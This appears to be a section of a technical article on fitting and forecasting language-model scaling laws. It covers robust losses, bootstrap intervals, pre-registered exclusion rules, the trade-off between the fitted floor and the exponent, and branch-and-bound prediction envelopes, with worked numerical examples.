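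Hog and colleagues also held out each of their 21 real datasets in turn. They sampled between one and 20 of the others, picked the model that did best on the sample at each level of compute, and tested it on the held-out dataset. It usually did worse there, because a high score on the few datasets used to choose a model is partly luck. Shrinking this gap to the size of the curve's ordinary residuals took eight sampled datasets for loss and all 20 for ROC AUC. With fewer datasets, a scaling law could fit the selected models' scores closely and still overestimate performance on new datasets.

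### Checks for a robust fit

Planting errors in simulated data directly tests whether a robust loss helps, because the true curve is known. An accurate forecast doesn't prove that the loss helped, since the data may have contained no outliers. The simulation should use the same x-values as the real study, since the effect of an error depends on its x-value.

As an example, the table uses five scores on the line y = 10 + 10x at x = 0 to 4, with one score lowered by 30. It shows how far the forecast at x = 7 is from the true value of 80.

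| Position of the planted error | Least squares | Huber, δ = 1 | Theil-Sen |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | +24 | +2 | 0 |
| x = 1 | +9 | +0.4 | 0 |
| x = 2 | −6 | −0.25 | 0 |
| x = 3 | −21 | −1 | 0 |
| x = 4 | −36 | −3 | 0 |

The Huber loss removes more than 90% of the damage in every row, but an error in the last score still does 12 times as much harm as the same error in the middle.

A realistic simulation adds ordinary noise and repeats the test hundreds of times, with planted errors of different sizes, including several next to each other. It should record the forecast error, how many planted errors the method misses and how many good points it rejects. It should also include clean data from a curve that the formula can't quite match, because a robust fit may reject good points there. The true parameters should vary too, because an optimiser that stops near its starting values, as the original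 Chinchilla fit did, looks accurate if the true values are nearby.

Deleting each real point in turn and refitting shows which measurements the forecast depends on. With the faulty score at x = 4, least squares forecasts 44 at x = 7. Deleting the faulty point raises this to 80, while deleting any other point changes it by at most 12. Deleting an accurate point with high leverage can also cause a large change. Deleting points one at a time can miss a group of similar errors. Removing one of the five odd Chinchilla runs leaves four that still distort the fit, so related runs should also be deleted together.

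Another check is to vary the threshold δ. In the same example, the Huber forecast at x = 7 falls from 77 at δ = 1 to 44 at δ = 12. Such a large change is a sign that the forecast depends heavily on a few points. A stable forecast is only mildly reassuring, because when the faulty point is far out at x = 10, the Huber fit is badly wrong for every δ.

Which runs are included in the fit matters as much. In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues released more than 4,000 checkpoints from models with varied shapes and training settings, and found that these choices affect the recommendations drawn from a scaling law. The interactive page *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* lets readers set the largest run included in the fit. Lowering this limit worsens the predictions for held-out runs at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, and eventually the fit collapses.

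### Bootstraps and intervals

The ordinary bootstrap resamples measurements as if their errors were independent. Models from the same family often share data, code and test software, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. Suppose 40 models come from eight families of five, and half of the variance of the noise is common to each family. The standard error of their average is then

√(1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5) = 1.7

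times as large as it would be with independent errors. Resampling whole families, rather than individual models, takes this into account. It works poorly with very few families, since four families give only 35 different resamples. For checkpoints, the unit to resample is the training run.

Bootstrap resampling can duplicate a faulty point, and a robust method that can handle one bad point may fail when there are three copies of it. If one of 12 points is faulty, 35% of ordinary resamples leave it out, 26% include it at least twice, and 7% include it at least three times. A plot of all the refitted forecasts is therefore more useful than the interval alone. If the forecasts fall into two clusters, the result may depend on a single point.

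The intervals also need testing. A 90% interval for a new measurement should contain it about 90% of the time, so it has to allow for noise in that measurement as well as uncertainty about the curve. With 20 independent held-out runs, two misses would be normal. If the intervals are accurate, four or more misses would occur 13% of the time and five or more only 4% of the time, so five would be a reason to doubt the intervals. Forecasts from one fit share the same slope and tend to miss together, so 20 of them are weaker evidence than 20 independent runs would be. Coverage should be reported with the width of the intervals, because a wide enough interval will contain any measurement.

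### Bad test points and convenient exclusions

A held-out run can itself be an outlier. If nine forecasts miss by 1% and one misses by 20%, the root mean square error is 6.4% and the median error is 1%. Neither number describes the result well, so it is better to list every error. Dropping the worst test point because the curve missed it would make almost any method look good. Measuring that model again or checking its logs for a fault is a better response. The median can be just as misleading as dropping the point, because the model with the large miss may be the first on a new trend.

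If a fault affects both the fitted data and the test data, the worse method can appear more accurate. Suppose the bug that cut the score at x = 4 from 50 to 20 also cuts the next score, at x = 5, from 60 to 30. Least squares predicts 36 and misses by 6. Theil-Sen predicts the correct score of 60 but appears to miss by 30. Testing some of the held-out models with different software would expose the fault.

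Exclusions chosen after seeing the forecast are harder for readers to detect. There are 78 ways to leave out one or two of 12 measurements, and each gives a somewhat different forecast. The excluded points don't have to be unusual to change the fit. If the newest of 12 evenly spaced points has a residual equal to the standard deviation of the noise, dropping it changes the slope by about two thirds of its standard error. People can choose exclusions that favor the forecast they expect without being dishonest, because they tend to look harder for faults in measurements that disagree with it.

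The best protection is to write down the rule before fitting. For a scaling law, it might be:

- Exclude unfinished runs, runs with fewer than one token per parameter, and the first 10% of checkpoints.
- Fit log loss with a Huber threshold of 1.345σ, with σ estimated from repeated runs.
- Fit runs up to 10^21 FLOP, predict every larger run, and report all the errors.

None of these exclusions depends on how far a run is from the curve. It's still reasonable to exclude a run if a fault is found later, but the evidence should come from something other than its residual, such as a training log. Every other run should get the same check. Researchers should then report the forecast with and without the excluded runs, as Besiroglu and colleagues did for the Chinchilla parameters, so that readers can see how much the exclusions change it.

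## Why do equally good fits give different forecasts?

Even with clean data and an exclusion rule fixed in advance, several curves can fit the same runs almost equally well but give different forecasts. This usually happens because the floor E and the exponent α can offset each other. Over a limited range of compute, a curve with a high floor and a large exponent looks much like one with a low floor and a small exponent.

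The table compares two made-up scaling laws, 2.00 + C^(−0.15) and 1.64 + 1.352 C^(−0.10), where C is compute relative to the smallest run.

| Compute | Loss with floor 2.00, exponent 0.15 | Loss with floor 1.64, exponent 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 2.992 |
| 10 | 2.708 | 2.714 |
| 100 | 2.501 | 2.493 |
| 10,000 | 2.251 | 2.178 |
| 100,000 | 2.178 | 2.068 |
| Unlimited | 2.000 | 1.640 |

Between 1 and 100 units of compute, the curves differ by at most about 0.008 in loss, or 0.3%. The Chinchilla formula had an average error of 0.77% on the Farseer runs even within the fitted range, so a real study could easily fail to tell these curves apart. Beyond the data, the low-floor curve reaches a loss of 2.178 with a tenth of the compute the high-floor curve needs, and it eventually falls below 2, which the high-floor curve never does.

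The slope explains why this happens. Let s be the fall in loss for each unit increase in the natural log of compute. For a power law with a floor,

s = α(L − E), so E = L − s/α

Runs near the middle of the range determine the loss L and slope s there fairly well. Here they are about 2.71 and 0.107, which gives a floor of 2.00 if α is 0.15 and 1.64 if α is 0.10. The only evidence about α is how quickly the slope shrinks as compute grows, and measuring that change takes more precise data, or a longer range, than measuring the slope itself. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem, because the data can't determine a single set of parameters.

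Czech and colleagues note that at very large compute, the floor makes up nearly all of the predicted loss. A distant forecast therefore depends most on the floor, which is the hardest parameter to estimate from a short range of data.

A robust loss doesn't remove the ambiguity, because neither curve has large residuals to down-weight. It can make the problem slightly worse, since it uses the data less efficiently when its threshold is low. A better optimiser such as VPNLS finds the best curve more reliably, but other curves still fit nearly as well.

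### The floor in real fits

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) shows the same trade-off in real training runs. It fits a power law with a floor to results from models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, over about four orders of magnitude in compute, and repeats the fit with different upper limits on the floor.

| Upper limit on the floor | Fitted floor | Fitted exponent |
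|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.013 | 0.048 |
| 0.50 | 0.118 | 0.050 |
| 1.00 | 0.372 | 0.055 |
| 2.00 | 0.885 | 0.068 |
| 95% of the lowest measured loss | 1.046 | 0.074 |

The fits with floors of 0.013 and 1.046 predict losses that differ by about 0.01 at the top of the measured range and by about 0.1 at 300 times that compute. Forcing the floor to zero lowered R² only from 0.997 to 0.993, although it left a run of positive residuals among the smallest models.

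Oddly, none of the fitted floors is at its limit. If 1.046 is the best value, a search with a limit of 2.00 should have found it too. The optimiser probably stopped early at different places where the fit was almost equally good, so the differences in the table come from both ambiguity in the fit and imperfect optimisation.

A formula with two power-law terms fitted these runs even better (R² of 0.9999) and gave a floor of 0.106. According to the paper, the data determine this floor. But the shallower of the two terms shrinks by only 7% with each tenfold increase in compute, so it behaves much like a floor over the measured range.

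Data can still rule out extreme values for the floor. When Barkeshli and colleagues left the floor out of a fit to six Pythia models, the exponent changed by nearly a factor of two, and the mean squared error was almost ten times as large.

### How far apart can equally good fits be?

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei measured the ambiguity on four published sets of 81 to 149 runs each: Chinchilla, Llama 3, Marin's Delphi series and a collection from Apple. They call the problem the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for very different models that fit the same data about equally well.

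The five-parameter Chinchilla formula was fitted with the usual Huber loss. This loss can have several local minima, so the standard procedure runs an optimiser from a grid of starting points and keeps the best result. With five values for each parameter, the grid has 3,125 starting points. The fits this search returned had average Huber losses between 2% and 180% above the minimum.

Mlodozeniec and Frei then looked for other curves that fitted the runs at least as well as the returned one, and took those with the highest and lowest predictions at 300 times the largest measured compute. The compute predicted to reach the same loss differed between these two curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

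These large compute ratios correspond to small differences in loss, because loss falls slowly with compute. According to the 240-run Chinchilla refit, starting from Chinchilla's scale, 14 times the compute would lower loss by about 3%, and 146 times would lower it by about 5%.

Some of the range in forecasts also comes from poor optimisation, since a worse fit is easier for other curves to match. Denser grids of starting points usually narrowed the range, but not always. On the Llama 3 data, a grid of 32 starting points found a better fit than the grid of 3,125. Mlodozeniec and Frei averaged the Huber loss over the runs and kept the optimiser's default stopping rules, so some searches may have stopped early, as the original Chinchilla fit did.

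A better search would still leave some ambiguity from noise, and we can estimate roughly how much. With independent Gaussian errors and a least-squares fit, a 95% interval for a prediction would include curves whose loss is up to about 3 to 5% above the minimum in datasets of this size. A fit 180% above the minimum is far outside that limit, so a better search could eliminate much of the range of forecasts for that dataset.

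Forecasts can remain ambiguous even when the optimisation is good. In a synthetic example, Mlodozeniec and Frei generated ten losses over four orders of magnitude in compute, with 2% noise, and found two curves that fitted within 1% of the minimum. At 300 times the largest measured compute, the curves differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. They designed the example so that several curves would fit well, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

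The Delphi runs, however, are evidence that a forecaster can pick a good curve even when others fit equally well. The run that Marin forecast to within 0.2% used about 275 times as much compute as the largest run in Mlodozeniec and Frei's Delphi fit.

### Searching a whole box of curves

An ordinary optimiser tests one set of parameters at a time, so it can't prove that it hasn't missed a better one. Mlodozeniec and Frei instead use branch and bound, a standard optimisation method that can rule out whole ranges of parameters at once. For a law with one variable, they rewrite the formula as

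L = E + c r^s

Here s is the log of compute relative to the smallest run, c is the smallest run's loss above the floor E, and r is the share of that excess that remains each time s rises by 1. Raising E, c or r never lowers the predicted loss of any run, so if each parameter is limited to a range, setting all three to their lowest values gives the lowest prediction for every run, and setting all three to their highest values gives the highest.

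For example, suppose three runs have losses of 3.00, 2.71 and 2.50 at 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, and s is the base-10 log of compute. The curves in the box with E from 2.2 to 2.3, c from 0.8 to 0.9, and r from 0.7 to 0.8 predict losses of 3.00 to 3.20 for the smallest run, 2.76 to 3.02 for the middle one and 2.59 to 2.88 for the largest. Every curve in the box overshoots the middle run by at least 0.05 and the largest by at least 0.09. Applying the Huber loss to these minimum errors, measured as differences in the log of the loss, gives a lower bound on the Huber loss of every curve in the box.

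The search for the best fit works as follows:

1. Start with one box that contains all the allowed parameter values.
2. Calculate the box's lower bound, test the curves at its lowest and highest corners, and remember the best curve found so far.
3. Discard the box if its lower bound is no better than the best curve's Huber loss.
4. Take the remaining box with the smallest lower bound, cut it in half across its widest side, and return to step 2 with both halves.
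5. Stop when the best curve is within a chosen tolerance of the smallest remaining lower bound.

Smaller boxes have tighter bounds, so the search always finishes eventually.

Another search finds the prediction envelope, which is the range of forecasts from all the curves that fit nearly as well as the best one. It also needs an upper bound on each box's Huber loss, which comes from the larger of the two corner misses for each run. To find the top of the envelope:

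1. Rank the boxes by the highest loss that any of their curves predicts at the target scale.
2. Discard any box whose curves all fit worse than the tolerance allows, such as 1% above the minimum.
3. Split the top-ranked box and rank the boxes again.
4. Stop when every curve in the top-ranked box is certain to fit within a slightly looser tolerance, and report that box's highest prediction.

The same search in reverse finds the bottom.

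In the three-parameter synthetic example, each of these searches took at most 45 seconds, but the worst-case amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of parameters. For the five-parameter formula, Mlodozeniec and Frei could certify how close a fit was to the minimum, but certified envelopes at tight tolerances required too much computation. The figures of 14 and 146 times therefore come from an ordinary local search, which may have missed more extreme curves.

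### What the envelope leaves out

The method guarantees that the fitting loss of its best curve is within the tolerance of the minimum, and that the envelope contains the forecast of every curve that fits within the tolerance. Both guarantees hold only for the chosen formula, fitting loss and parameter ranges.

In the synthetic example, the forecasts miss the true value because the fitted formula has the wrong form. The true curve has no floor and follows two power laws, with an exponent of 0.47 up to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP and 0.33 beyond that. The fitted formula is a single power law with a floor, so the fit represents the change in exponent as an approach to a floor. At 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the envelope for fits within 1% of the minimum runs from 0.120 to 0.239, while the true value is 0.045.

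The 1% that defines an envelope is a tolerance on the fit, not a probability, so the envelope isn't a confidence interval. With ten runs, three parameters and Gaussian noise of unknown size, a rough 95% interval from least squares would include curves with a sum of squares up to 80% above the minimum. A 1% envelope is therefore much too narrow to represent the noise in such a small dataset. Each loss in the four real datasets comes from a single training run, so repeating the runs with new seeds could move the whole envelope.

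### Reducing the ambiguity

The most direct remedy is to test over a wider range of compute. In the example with floors of 2.00 and 1.64, a run at 1,000 units would separate the curves by 0.04, more than four times their largest gap between 1 and 100. An analyst could then refit the low-floor curve, but even the best curve with an exponent of 0.10 would be off by up to 0.013, compared with 0.007 over the shorter range.

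*4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) shows that fitting over a narrower range of compute can change the fitted exponent. The paper studies a simplified model of training in which the best model size should, in theory, grow as compute to the power 0.5. Narrowing the range of compute from a factor of 100 to a factor of 25 moved the fitted exponent from 0.51 to 0.58.

Analysts can also choose each new run by how much it should reduce uncertainty at the target scale relative to its cost. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this method, which often came close to the accuracy of a fit to all the available runs with only about 10% of the total training budget. If the full set of runs covers too narrow a range to determine the floor, however, a subset chosen this way won't determine it either. A wider range is more likely to include a change in exponent,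 which a single power law can't describe.

Outside knowledge about the floor or the exponent can replace some of the missing data. Liu and Gore fix the exponent for compute at 1/6, which follows if the exponents for model size and data are both 1/3, as their theory implies. Fitting this law to 18 compute-optimal losses gives a floor of 1.52 and an R² of 0.995. The high R² is only weak support for the theory, since other exponents might fit about as well. If the true law were 2.00 + C^(−0.15), assuming an exponent of 1/6 would raise the fitted floor to 2.07 but change predictions between 1 and 100 units of compute by less than 0.003. Forecasts at much larger compute would be too high, but the residuals would barely show the error.

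A prior on the floor itself is hard to justify, because nobody has an independent value for the entropy of natural text. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that there is no true generative model of language from which to calculate it. Researchers can calculate the entropy of artificial text generated by a known process, so they could use such text to test whether a fitting method recovers the right floor.

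Bayesian averaging combines the forecasts of many curves, weighting each curve by how well it fits the data and how plausible it seemed beforehand. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* does this approximately, with a neural network trained on artificial curves drawn from a prior. The paper reports better uncertainty estimates on many real scaling curves than standard sampling methods produce, and better than those of similar networks without a prior designed for scaling laws. When the data can't distinguish between two floors, the average still depends on the prior, so the forecaster should show the result under at least one other reasonable prior.

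Reporting an envelope requires no weights, and envelopes for several formulas cover some of the error that an envelope for one formula misses. Envelopes also show whether the ambiguity affects a decision. Suppose a developer will pay for a run of 100,000 units only if its loss will be below 2.10. The high-floor curve predicts 2.178 and the low-floor curve predicts 2.068, so another pilot run may be worth its cost. If the developer only needs a loss below 2.30, both predictions are low enough to justify going ahead.
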